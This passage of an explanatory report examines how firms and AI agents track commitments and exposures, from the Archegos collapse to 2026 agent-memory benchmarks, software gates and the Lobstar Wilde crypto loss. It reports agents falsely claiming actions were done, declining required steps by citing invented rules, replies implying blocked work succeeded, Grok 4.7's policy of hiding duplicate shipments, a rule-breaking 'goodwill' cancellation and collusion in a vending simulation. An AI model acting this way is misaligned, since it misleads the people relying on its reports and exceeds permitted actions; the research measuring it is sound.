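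Archegos then used the cheaper swaps for long positions too. By September 2020 more than 75% of its holdings at the bank were long, so the reason for the low rate no longer applied, but the bank did not restore the old rate. The margin was also a fixed dollar amount, so it shrank as a share of each position when prices rose. By then that share averaged 5.9%.

The bank asked Archegos to balance its portfolio by betting against market indexes, such as the S&P 500. This lowered the net exposure without removing much of the risk. In March 2021 the gross exposure was $21 billion and the net was $7 billion, which implies about $14 billion long and $7 billion short. If every share fell by 10%, Archegos would lose $1.4 billion on its long positions and gain $0.7 billion on its short ones. If only the shares in its long positions fell by 10%, it would lose $1.4 billion with no offsetting gain. Credit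 Suisse found that the index bets failed to hedge the large positions and gave Archegos a reason to add more of those positions.

The bank's risk model also had problems. It estimated "potential exposure", the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the least likely 5% of outcomes. In August 2020 the estimate was nearly $530 million, against a limit of $20 million, but staff had stopped trusting the model after a change in method. On March 5, 2021, three weeks before the default, the model estimated only about $220,000. A separate crash test also showed losses well over the limit for months. The bank switched to a milder test, which Archegos also failed, and later doubled the limit.

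In February 2021 an analyst who monitored Archegos warned that the bank saw only "a vertical slice" of Archegos's portfolio. The bank knew which shares Archegos held across all its banks, but not how many. If one of those stocks ran into trouble, the analyst wrote, every bank would try to sell at the same time. The analyst's manager later claimed not to have focused on that part of the message, and nobody raised the warning at the committee meeting on Archegos in March.

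The bank instead spent those weeks asking for more margin, while Archegos put off the bank's calls and withdrew $2.4 billion that its gains entitled it to. On March 12 the bank also renewed $13 billion of swaps for two years, apparently by mistake. An analyst had told a trader to hold off, but a junior employee had already confirmed the renewal to Archegos. A second trader then approved it, assuming that a colleague had checked. The renewal shows how a firm can take on a commitment that the person responsible has just decided against, though it did not change the outcome.

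### The week of the collapse

On March 22 ViacomCBS announced that it would sell $3 billion of new stock, and its share price fell. Archegos bought more to support its positions, but its capital dropped from $36.2 billion to $32.7 billion on March 23 and to $16.9 billion the next day. That evening it began telling its banks that it could not pay the $10.7 billion they were about to demand.

On a joint call on March 25, Archegos told the banks that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and $9–10 billion of capital left. It asked them to hold off while it sold its positions gradually, but they refused. The banks still did not pool their figures, and on later calls lawyers read out a script reminding everyone not to disclose their Archegos positions. Credit Suisse declared a default on March 26 and took almost four weeks to sell 97% of what it held.

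Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. The banks' ignorance of Archegos's total exposure helps to explain why so many were in trouble at once, but it cannot explain why some lost so much more than others. In October 2020, Archegos told Credit Suisse that it was the only one of the fund's main banks that neither adjusted margin on the swaps as conditions changed nor set margin on the portfolio as a whole. Higher margin would have protected Credit Suisse even if it had never learned the total. The special committee concluded that the risks had been "in plain sight" since at least September 2020.

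Regulators have since closed part of the gap. US firms have had to report their share-based swaps to data repositories since November 2021, according to CSFME, a research group on securities lending. The SEC also proposed making investors publicly report large swap positions but dropped the plan in June 2025, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*. Banks therefore still depend heavily on what their clients choose to disclose, although they have been getting better information from clients since the collapse, according to a Federal Reserve (2024) speech. The Federal Reserve (2023) fined UBS, which by then owned Credit Suisse, $268.5 million over the affair, and the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the accompanying order in May.

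Archegos could work out its own total and hid it from the banks. A firm with twenty purchasing agents may not know its total even though nobody is hiding anything. But unlike any of the banks, the firm owns all the accounts and can add them up without anyone's permission. A supplier that deals with only one of the agents is in the banks' position, because it can't see what the other nineteen have ordered.

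### Exposures without a price

An agent can also commit its principal to things that have no obvious dollar value. Suppose six agents each promise a customer that the firm's only engineer will check some drawings by Friday, and each check takes a day. Each promise is reasonable on its own, but together the firm has promised six days of work in a five-day week. Promises like these can at least be measured in hours, so a firm can add them up and compare the total with the time available.

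Confidential data is harder to add up. One agent might tell a supplier how many parts the firm needs, and another might tell the same supplier when the new product goes on sale. Each fact could be harmless alone, but together they reveal the firm's plans. Access poses a different problem because it lasts. If an agent gives a contractor a password for an afternoon's work and never cancels it, the firm is still exposed after the job is finished. Nothing an agent does later can offset an irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's files, so a net figure is meaningless for such acts.

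A firm could give each act a score, say from 1 to 10, and stop an agent when its total reaches 50. The main argument for scoring is that a ledger kept only in dollars counts these exposures as zero. Even a rough score would help the firm notice twenty small grants of access that nobody would have questioned individually. Scores also make agents comparable, so a reviewer with limited time knows which one to check first. People already put prices on such exposures, as when an insurer covers a data breach or a contract sets a daily penalty for late delivery.

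The objection is that the total looks like a measurement but is made up of guesses. If leaking the customer list scores 8 and a late reply scores 1, the system treats one leak as no worse than eight late replies. Few managers would agree with that if asked directly, but the total hides the comparison. An agent with a score of 20 could also leak the list and still be well below its limit. Raising the score for a leak to 1,000 would fix this case, but the score would then amount to a ban, which the firm could have written more simply.

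The objection is strongest for acts that a firm cannot undo, and separate approval handles these better than any score. For other acts, a firm can keep separate totals in concrete units, such as hours promised, people with access and confidential files shared, and set a limit on each. It can convert an item into dollars where a contract or an insurer sets the price. Scores are still useful for deciding what to review first, since a poor guess there wastes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't authorise the agent to do anything.

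## How agents lose track of what they owe and hold

A firm can add up its exposures only if its agents keep track of what they have promised and hold. Petersson found in 2025, using the original *Vending-Bench*, that early agents often failed at this. Andon Labs made the second version harder, yet Claude Opus 5 finished its competitive runs in mid-2026 with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Agents that can run a shop for a simulated year still lose track of particular promises and holdings, and researchers have begun to measure the different ways this happens.

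### Promises with nothing behind them

Some of the promises an agent makes are impossible to keep from the start. A chatbot may agree to remind a user of something tomorrow morning, even though its software will not run again until the user next writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave five models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks, monitoring and other follow-up work. In some set-ups the model had no way to act later, while in others it had a scheduler, a memory store or a way to pass work to a human.

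When four small open models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, 45.9% of their replies were faulty. These replies promised something that nothing would carry out, or reported an action as done when it had never happened. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, mainly because it tended to decline or ask for details instead. Its true failure rate may be higher, since GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the replies, including its own.

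All five models sometimes made a promise they could have kept with a tool they had, then never called the tool. Suppose the purchasing agent writes to its valve supplier, "We'll confirm the quantity on Thursday," and sets no reminder. The firm is now committed, but nothing will remind the agent on Thursday. Not knowing when they would run again does not seem to explain the models' failure. When Tang and colleagues gave them that information in plain words, the open models' failures fell by nearly half where no tool could help, but did not fall at all where a scheduler was available.

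### Missing the moment to act

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something at the right time, such as taking a pill at nine. It differs from recalling a fact when asked. An agent may correctly answer that the supplier expects an email on Thursday and still fail to send it that day. *TriggerBench* (2026) tested both abilities in language models. With 100,000 tokens of text to search (roughly 75,000 words), the models' recall was almost perfect, but their ability to act without a prompt declined sharply.

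*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), released in July, is the most detailed test of this ability. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study how ageing and illness affect prospective memory. The agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three everyday activities to move on. It also sees a menu that mixes its pending tasks with decoys, and decides which tasks, if any, to carry out now.

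The week has 81 scored tasks, some due at a set time and others when something happens. The agent sees the time only if it checks the clock, and sees news only if it checks ten other channels, such as email and a bank balance. Fifteen tasks depend on news from one of these channels. Seven come up on one day and are due on a later one, and eleven updates cancel, replace or reschedule a task. Liu and Gabriel confirmed that a perfect player could do everything on time, so any miss is the agent's fault.

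They score each run with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of tasks the agent did when they were due. FP (false positives) is the number of times it did something that was not due, and FN (false negatives) is the number of due tasks it failed to do. An agent that did every task on time and nothing else would score 100%.

Eight models went through the week in eight set-ups. In the simplest, a single agent worked without help. Others gave it a to-do list, periodic reminders to check the channels, or three helper agents that reported to a coordinator. Two of the set-ups applied different voting rules to the helpers' existing proposals instead of running the models again.

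The abstract gives 65.1% as the score of the best method, "a GPT-5.4 agent", but in the results tables 65.1% is the average of all eight models when each agent could choose whether to switch on reminders. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up, the highest score in the study.

Even so, the agents were poor at the tasks that most resemble business commitments. In the best set-up for each kind of task, the eight models together completed only 50% of the tasks that carried over from an earlier day and 47% of those whose instructions had changed. In one run, GPT-5.4 did its current task but dropped an older one due at the same step. In another, it missed a task because it never checked the channel for library holds. A purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it never opened the inbox where the warehouse sends delivery notes.

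### Missed actions and false alarms

An agent can miss fewer tasks by acting more often, but it will also do more things nobody needs. The table shows this for five of the set-ups in Liu and Gabriel's study.

| Set-up | Tasks done on time that required checking the clock | False alarms, all eight models | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.4% | 199 | 60.0% |
| To-do list | 45.3% | 134 | 62.8% |
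| Optional reminders | 54.7% | 178 | 65.1% |
| Reminders every 30 minutes | 60.4% | 489 | 57.8% |
| Majority vote of three helpers | 67.7% | 655 | 37.2% |

The majority vote caught the most clock-based tasks and had by far the most false alarms. The to-do list produced the fewest false alarms, but its agents did only 37.5% of the tasks that carried over from earlier days, compared with 44.6% for the single agent. This may be because the instructions limited the list to five items and told the agent to keep the most urgent ones, which made a promise due in three days an obvious one to drop.

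F1 weights a miss and a false alarm equally, but a firm would not always do so. Suppose ten payments are due. An agent that makes five of them and no others scores 67%, and so does an agent that makes all ten plus ten that nobody is owed. The first leaves the firm with late fees and annoyed suppliers, while the second sends out money the firm may not get back. If the task were sending reminder emails, the agent that sent too many would probably do less harm than the one that sent too few.

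Better recall alone can increase false alarms. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several memory systems on the same simulated week. With no added memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 39 of the 81 tasks on time and had 46 false alarms. With MemoryOS, a general-purpose memory system, it did 49 on time but had 67 false alarms. MemoryOS retrieved relevant notes, and the agent seems to have taken their relevance as a reason to act.

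Bei and colleagues then tried their own system, which stores each intention with its trigger and decides separately whether it is time to act. Haiku 4.5 now did 52 tasks on time with 6 false alarms, but it received graded feedback after each simulated day, which few working agents get. GPT-4o improved without such feedback, from 32 tasks on time and 19 false alarms to 48 tasks and 5 false alarms. An agent can therefore reduce misses and false alarms together, although GPT-4o still failed to do 33 of the 81 tasks on time. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may do better.

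### Cancelled promises

An agent must also stop acting on a promise that no longer applies. In one of Bei and colleagues' examples, the agent is supposed to call an insurance desk at a set time, but a later message cancels the call. An agent using the A-Mem memory system proposed the call too early, prompted by a related event, and proposed it again after the cancellation. In a business, the same error could mean paying an invoice that the supplier had already withdrawn.

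Agents can also drop a promise because the wrong person tells them to. Under Singh's rules, only the creditor or the context group can release a debtor from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in group chats. When a participant with no right to release the promise told the agent to drop it, GPT-6.1 Sol responded correctly only 17% of the time, or 83% when its instructions included a policy on releasing promises. Some smaller models had the opposite problem and often mishandled the creditor's own instructions.

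When the conversation between the promise and the moment to act was longer, some models forgot the promise, but others kept it because they forgot the improper cancellation. A test that counted only the promises kept would count that forgetting as success.

### Lobstar Wilde after the restart

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to give a stranger about $300 and instead gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency. Its developer, Nick Pash (pashpashpash), explained what happened in the post *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents. Pash gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and freedom to trade. Strangers then created a coin named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million coins. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin at a time and sending it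 to people who begged for money.

A tool request with a name more than 200 characters long entered the agent's history. The company running the model then rejected every request containing that history, and the agent stopped responding for over six hours. OpenClaw normally has the agent save important facts to disk before compaction, but that step never ran. Compaction also failed, because it needs a working call to the model. Pash had to start a new session with an empty context window.

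The agent's files survived, including its notes and a description of its personality, but none of them mentioned the 52 million coins. Pash told the agent to read its old conversations and catch up. It picked up its tastes and habits again within minutes, including the gifts to beggars, but did not work out that it already owned a large stock of coins.

A user then asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in another cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of its own coin and checked its balance only afterwards. It saw 52 million coins, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent every one to the user.

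The wallet had shown the position correctly, but the agent was wrong about where the coins had come from. Comparing the balances before and after the purchase would have revealed the mistake. The old conversations were still on disk, and the agent had just read them, but it seems to have looked for what it used to do rather than what it owned. An agent can therefore lose track of a fact after a restart even when the text containing it survives.

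ForkLog (2026) reports another explanation from an X user called Branch, who said the agent meant to send 52,439 coins, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from the trading software and sent 52.439 million. Pash's version is more convincing because Pash had access to the agent's records, and the agent itself posted that it had sent its entire holdings. A misplaced decimal point would be unlikely to produce a number that matched its whole balance. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the agent's records.

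Accounts of the loss also differ. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000, while the agent put it at a quarter of a million dollars in its post, close to ForkLog's estimate of the coins' value at the time of the transfer. The recipient sold them for about $40,000, because the sale was large enough to push the price down. After the price recovered, the same coins would have been worth $440,000. The $40,000 is the best guide to what the agent could have raised by selling everything at once. None of these figures is a loss of Pash's own money, since the coins were a gift and the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of that day.

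### Parallel workers and shared state

A firm with several agents can lose track of what it owes even if each agent remembers everything it has done. Suppose two purchasing agents both see that $20,000 remains in the budget, and each then places an order for $15,000. Each order is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $10,000.

Databases have long had ways to prevent such conflicts. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; released in October 2026) argues that teams of agents need similar protection. It defines a task's footprint as everything the task reads and writes, including the agent's own context, the team's shared plan and outside systems. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. Most software for running teams of agents tracks the order of tasks but not their footprints.

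Their main example is an update to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. One worker removes an outdated setting from a core component, and three others then update the code that depends on it. One of the three still reads the deleted setting in code that seldom runs, an error called a stale read. The combined program therefore fails its tests, although every worker has finished its own task. Two of the workers also edit the same test file, and one overwrites the other's version. This lost update may go unnoticed because the tests can still pass with the wrong set-up data.

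Mraz and colleagues ran the Django update and three other coding tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and averaged the results over five runs. Parallel work did little harm on the easiest task, where workers with no coordination finished up to 2.4 times faster and later workers repaired earlier mistakes. On two tasks with vaguer descriptions of the fault, every plan was defective, however the team scheduled the work. On the Django task, running the workers in parallel cut the time by about 40% compared with running them one at a time, but it produced stale reads and lost updates.

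The researchers then gave the failed Django plan back to the planning model, which found the dependencies it had missed. The repaired plan worked with both models and ran 1.23 times as fast as doing the tasks one at a time. This saved about 19% of the time, so avoiding the conflicts took back about half of what parallel work had saved.

Four coding tasks are too few to show how often conflicts occur in business. Conflicts would probably be harder for purchasing agents to repair, because a firm cannot unsend an order the way a coding team can throw away a bad version and start again.

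### Damage from rewriting records

An agent can also damage a record by editing it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using documents from 52 fields of work. In one test, the model had to split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each document went through ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and software compared the result with the original by meaning instead of exact wording.

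The three best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content over the 20 edits. The average loss for all 19 was 50%. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60% of those ten times as long.

About 80% of the total loss came from sudden failures, although these averages suggest slow decay. A model would often restore a document almost perfectly several times and then lose 10 to 30 percentage points or more in one round trip. At least one such failure occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's. Five accurate edits are therefore weak evidence that the sixth will be accurate.

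Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest ones more often kept an item but got it wrong. In a list of debts, a wrong entry, such as $1,200 instead of $12,000, is harder to spot than a missing one because the list still has the right number of lines. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with simple tools for editing files and running code. The models did slightly worse with the tools than without them, partly because they often rewrote whole files by hand when they could have run code.

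Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later clarification by the same three authors, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps and points out that working systems can add checks and specialised tools. This objection is fair, since few firms would have a model retype an entire ledger twenty times without checking it. Python files lost less than 1% on average. The models are also months old, and progress has been fast. GPT-4o preserved 15% of the content, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, preserved 72%. The safest lesson is that a firm should not let an agent rewrite its whole list of promises whenever one changes.

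### Memories that age

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) does include newer models. It tests how an agent's memory changes over months of use. The researchers generated long series of conversations and planted facts in them, such as budgets and project decisions. Some of these facts later changed. The researchers tested ten memory systems, usually over 50 sessions. The table shows four of these systems with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

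| Memory system | Facts missing by session 50 (Luna / Haiku) | Changed facts answered with an old value (Luna / Haiku) |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the full history | 0% / 0% | 54% / 56% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% / 1% | 6% / 4% |
| Running summary | 56% / 60% | 13% / 35% |
| Memory that the model consolidates | 97% / 88% | 4% / 13% |

Suppose the agent and its supplier agree on $12,000 for the valves and later lower the price to $11,400. An agent that searches its full history has both emails but may find the old price. An agent that consolidates its memory will probably have the new price, because consolidation tends to keep the latest value of whatever has changed. But it may lose the cancellation fee that the two sides agreed on in the first week and never mentioned again. Many dormant commitments, like that fee, go unmentioned until they matter.

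The model did well on both measures when it managed its own notes, which is encouraging because many agents already keep such notes. But GPT-4o mini, a much older and weaker model, lost 76% of the facts with the same system. The researchers found that a stronger model helps only with the parts of the memory system that the model itself runs. It usually keeps better notes when it writes the memory, but it cannot use a passage that a search index fails to find.

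The agents' replies often gave no sign of the problem. As similar entries built up in a searchable history, one older model increasingly answered with a value that belonged to someone else. It rarely admitted that it did not know, though the instructions discouraged this by asking for a bare value. Agents also did worse on tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to the user's gym, than when researchers asked for the fact directly. Most of the wrong drafts looked complete, and the agents asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of cases.

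Totals were especially hard. Agents that searched their history could barely count related items, even when there were only a few. Agents with the whole history in the context window also became less accurate as the number of items grew. So an agent that can answer questions about any single contract may still get the firm's total exposure wrong.

Upgrading the model can cause losses too. By session 50, the consolidated memory had lost 30% of its facts with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 88% with the newer Haiku 5.5. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the model partway through a run begun with Haiku 4.5, the memory lost 64 percentage points more of its facts than in a matching run without the swap. The swap made almost no difference to searchable histories, which do not depend on a model to rewrite them. A firm that upgrades its agent while contracts are open could lose promises that the old model had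 kept track of.

### Two hundred promises at 99% each

Even a very reliable agent will miss something if it has enough commitments to track. If an agent has n independent commitments and keeps each with probability p, it will miss n(1 − p) of them on average, and the chance of at least one miss is 1 − pⁿ. With 200 commitments and a 99% chance of keeping each, it will miss two on average, and the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

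At 99.9%, the chance of at least one miss falls to 18%. To lower it to 5%, the agent must miss no more than about one commitment in 3,900. No experiment described here comes close to measuring reliability that precisely. PM-Bench has 81 tasks, so a single miss puts an agent below 99%.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but many of the failures above would affect several promises at once. Suppose an agent records all 200 promises in one file and has a 1% chance of losing the file in a crash. The agent keeps every promise if the file survives and breaks them all if it doesn't. Each promise still has a 99% chance of being kept, and the expected number of misses is still two. But the chance of any miss is now 1% instead of 87%, and any miss now means that all 200 promises are broken.

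Copies of one model can also share a mistake. If a supplier writes 04/05 for 4 May and the model reads it as 5 April, twenty agents may all get their delivery dates wrong. One missed promise can also cause others. If the firm forgets to pay for its valves, the supplier may hold back the next shipment, and the firm then breaks promises to customers that its agents remembered. In that case, a 99% rate from tests of separate promises would overstate how reliably the firm keeps its promises.

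Such losses can be uneven. In the Microsoft document tests, GPT-5.4 lost 28% of the content on average, yet 45% of its runs had no sudden failure. A firm that tested the agent with the single file for a month would most likely see it keep every promise. To find the weakness, the firm would have to crash the agent on purpose and check which promises it still had after restarting.

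## Records kept by the agent and records kept outside it

A list of promises is useful only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the firm paid for its valves on the 12th, and on the 20th the supplier's new bookkeeper emails to ask about the invoice. Whether the agent pays again depends partly on how it receives the record of the first payment.

If the agent has only a transcript of its work, it must search the transcript for the payment. It may also have its own notes, which nobody has checked. Outside software can keep an accurate checklist and show it to the agent, with a line such as "valve invoice: paid". The software can also apply the record to the current message and issue a directive, such as "Already paid. Do not pay again." Or it can act as a gate between the agent and the bank and block a second payment, even if the agent tries to make it.

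### Forty-four messages about one project

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared these arrangements. They kept the model, rules and projects the same and varied how the agent received the record. In the main test, each project was a purchasing plan with ten steps, such as choosing a vendor or obtaining an insurance certificate, and some steps depended on others. Over 44 messages, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one midway and changed the prerequisites of others. The user also set traps by asking for steps too early, asking about the cancelled step and mentioning finished steps as if they were new requests. One message legitimately told the agent to redo a step.

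The software tracks the project as a "task-state machine", which gives every step one of four statuses. A step is *cancelled* if the user has cancelled it, *done* if it has a valid receipt, *blocked* if something it requires is not yet done, and *to do* otherwise. The agent may repeat a finished step only if the user explicitly orders it.

Each step in the test has a code that appears in the project brief, and each request carries a new work-order number. A step counts as done only when the agent writes a receipt, which is a line combining the two. Claiming that the work is finished or repeating an old receipt has no effect. The agent writes these receipts itself, so they are weaker evidence than a bank's confirmation of a payment. In a second version of the test, the agent called software tools that stamped the work-order number into a file.

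Zhang and colleagues sort every mistake into six types:

| Error | What the agent does | Equivalent in the valve order |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without an order to redo it | Pays the invoice twice |
| Superseded | Performs a cancelled step | Buys valves after the firm has cancelled the purchase |
| Premature | Performs a blocked step | Pays before the valves arrive |
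| Omission | Fails to perform a step that is ready | Never pays |
| Unrequested | Performs a different step from the one requested | Orders pumps when asked for valves |
| Refused redo | Declines a repeat that the user has ordered | Won't reorder after the firm rejects a faulty batch |

A project counts as a success only if the agent makes none of these errors across all 44 messages. A program checks the receipts by exact matching, so the grading doesn't rely on a model.

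### How much each kind of record helped

The table shows the share of 128 projects that succeeded. Qwen3-235B and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. "Reasoning" means the model worked through each message before replying.

| How the record reached the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, lenient scoring | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
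| Transcript only | 38% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Agent's own notes | 70% | 81% | not tested | not tested |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 79% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive | 84% | 90% | 88% | 68% |
| Directive and gate | 98% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Strict scoring probably understates the value of the checklist. The agent sometimes declined a request but quoted its code and work-order number in the refusal, and strict scoring counted this as performing the step. Lenient scoring, which ignores such cases, puts the checklist at 79%. With that scoring, neither the difference between the checklist and directives nor the difference between directives and the gate is large enough to be statistically clear.

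The version with software tools avoids this ambiguity, because a tool call is either made or not. Across 50 projects, Qwen3-235B succeeded 34% of the time with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with the gate. The advantage of directives over the checklist therefore seems real, but this model gained almost nothing from the gate once it had directives.

When Qwen3.6-35B used tools, it scored 88% both with and without the gate, although a gate should matter more for a model that ignores directives, as this one often did. If the user asked for a blocked step, the model would perform the missing earlier steps unprompted and then the requested one. The gate allowed each action because each was permissible by the time the model took it. A stricter gate that also refused anything the user had not requested raised success to 96%.

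### The step the agent repeated

In one project, the agent obtained the delivery insurance certificate at message 15. At message 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number, but did not tell the agent to redo the step. Under the brief, the agent was to perform each step once and, if the user mentioned a finished step again, confirm that it was done.

With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B booked the certificate again. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was already marked done, but still booked it again. With the directive, it replied that it had completed the work under the earlier number and booked nothing. It did the same with the gate in place, so there was no repeat booking for the gate to block.

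Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 messages of this kind, changing one thing at a time. With the transcript alone, the agent repeated the finished step in 21% of replies. Adding the checklist to the user's message cut this to 10%, and adding the directive cut it to 1%. In the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window, the checklist made no difference and the directive reduced the rate only to 9%.

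In 42 of the 52 repeats that the researchers read closely, the agent never mentioned that it had already done the step. It confirmed that the earlier steps were complete, then repeated the step. A purchasing agent could similarly check that the valves had arrived and the amount was right, then pay an invoice it had paid the week before.

The agent seemed to rely on its own earlier receipt to tell whether a step was done. It repeated the step in 36% of replies when the researchers rewrote the receipt as ordinary prose, and in 79% when they deleted it. Compaction can also rewrite or delete receipts in an agent's history. The effect was much weaker with software tools, where deleting the record raised repeats only from 9% to 13%. Even so, a harness can easily copy receipts word for word into each new summary.

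### Notes the agent writes itself

Surprisingly, the agent did better with its own unchecked notes than with an accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to stick to a status it has written down than one it has only read. The evidence for this is thin. Under lenient scoring, the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 2, and in 24 of 26 cases where the agent repeated a step on request, it had already marked that step done in its own notes.

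Searching old messages was a poor substitute for either kind of list. Agents that saw the brief, the last two exchanges and the results of a memory search completed none of the 128 projects, mostly because they left steps undone. Adding search results to the full transcript raised success from 38% to 67% with one search method and to 43% with another.

Notes helped more in the group chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*. Smaller models often acknowledged that someone had cancelled a request, then carried it out when its condition came true several messages later. Keeping a ledger of which promises were still open stopped this in four of the five models tested. GPT-6 Luna was right 49% of the time when it had only a written policy on who may cancel a promise, and 83% when it also kept a ledger.

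An agent's own notes are unreliable if the agent is dishonest, as Grok 4.7 showed with its written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematical research in which only a coordinating agent can edit the task ledger, and only under fixed rules. The agents doing the work therefore cannot mark their own tasks finished. The system solved 11 problems in two months, though this does not show how much the ledger contributed.

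### What a gate cannot do

A gate that blocks duplicate payments cannot make the agent send a payment in the first place. Zhang and colleagues counted 68 omissions across ten sets of runs with the gate, which covered 1,280 projects. In 35 of them, the software's record was wrong and the directive listed a step as blocked when it was ready. In 17, the agent declined a step that the directive required, sometimes citing an invented rule or a project termination that never happened. In the other 16, the agent wrote the wrong code or number.

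The user in the test also asks for every step, so omissions are less likely than they would be in business. An agent with no memory that tried to do whatever the user asked would score 99% with this gate in place. A supplier waiting for payment may not send a reminder, so the agent needs a prompt on the due date as well as a gate.

Reasoning also reduces the need for outside control. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each reply, its success rate with the transcript alone rose from 38% to 80%, and moving from one kind of record to the next made no statistically clear difference in the ten-step projects. The stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning and working only from the transcript, completed all 32 of its fifteen-step projects. Without the sentence telling it to perform each step once, it completed only 16. Strong models of late 2026 may therefore need little help when the plan is short and the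 rules are clear. The experiment doesn't show how they would manage 200 open contracts.

A gate can make an agent perform worse when the gate's software has to judge whether a task is due. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PM-Bench, the simulated week in which the agent must notice for itself when to act. The benchmark's F1 score penalizes both misses and false alarms. Qwen3-235B scored 67% with only the transcript, 77% with a checklist and 70% with a gate. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63%, 72% and 55%, so it did worse with the gate than with only the transcript.

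That gate relied on a separate call to the same model to decide which tasks were due. With Qwen3.6-35B, this call identified only 37% of the due tasks. The gate refused about 21 of the agent's choices per run, and about 17 of those were correct. A gate that refused only finished or cancelled tasks scored 66%, still below the checklist. These results come from repeated runs of one simulated week, so the exact scores may not carry over to other work. For a firm, a gate is much better suited to questions it can settle from its records, such as whether it has already paid an invoice, than to questions of interpretation, such as whether a supplier's vague email means that the valves are ready.

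The agent may also fail to tell anyone that the gate stopped it. In 70 of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's reply read as if the work had gone through, because the agent learned of the refusal only with the next message. When the software told the agent immediately and let it rewrite its reply, there were no such misleading replies in 89 refusals.

### Airline rules and LedgerAgent

The same researchers tried a gate on τ²-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers. In its airline tasks, the booking system does not enforce its own cancellation rules, so the agent has to. Qwen3-235B turned the airline's policy document into 16 rules, and software checked each proposed change to a booking against them. The table gives the results of 100 runs with each arrangement.

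| What the agent had besides the policy document | Tasks passed | Rule-breaking changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules on display | 52% | 4 |
| A warning that it could override | 49% | 8 |
| A gate | 54% | 0 |

The agent passed almost as many tasks with the display as with the gate, and the difference could be due to chance. The gate had a clearer advantage in blocking every rule-breaking change, and one forbidden refund may matter more to a firm than a slightly higher pass rate. In one run with the overridable warning, a simulated customer said that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent went ahead with it as a "goodwill gesture".

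The gate barely helped Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73% of tasks without it and 75.5% with it. The model rarely attempted a rule violation that the gate could detect. Most of its wrong changes were actions that the rules allowed but that had the wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment method.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) combines a displayed ledger with a gate. The ledger records only facts from successful lookups in the company's systems, not the agent's belief that a change went through. If the agent changes a booking, the ledger keeps the old details until the agent looks the booking up again. The gate checks proposed changes against 28 handwritten rules for airline, retail and telecom tasks. It can allow a change, send it back with an explanation or block it.

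They ran every task four times. On retail tasks, the ledger and gate raised Kimi K2.5's pass rate on a single try from 57.5% to 70.6%, and the share of tasks it passed on all four tries from 24.6% to 41.2%. Passing on all four tries matters more to a firm whose agent handles the same kind of order every day. Averaged over all four kinds of task, the three models in the main comparison gained 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points on a single try.

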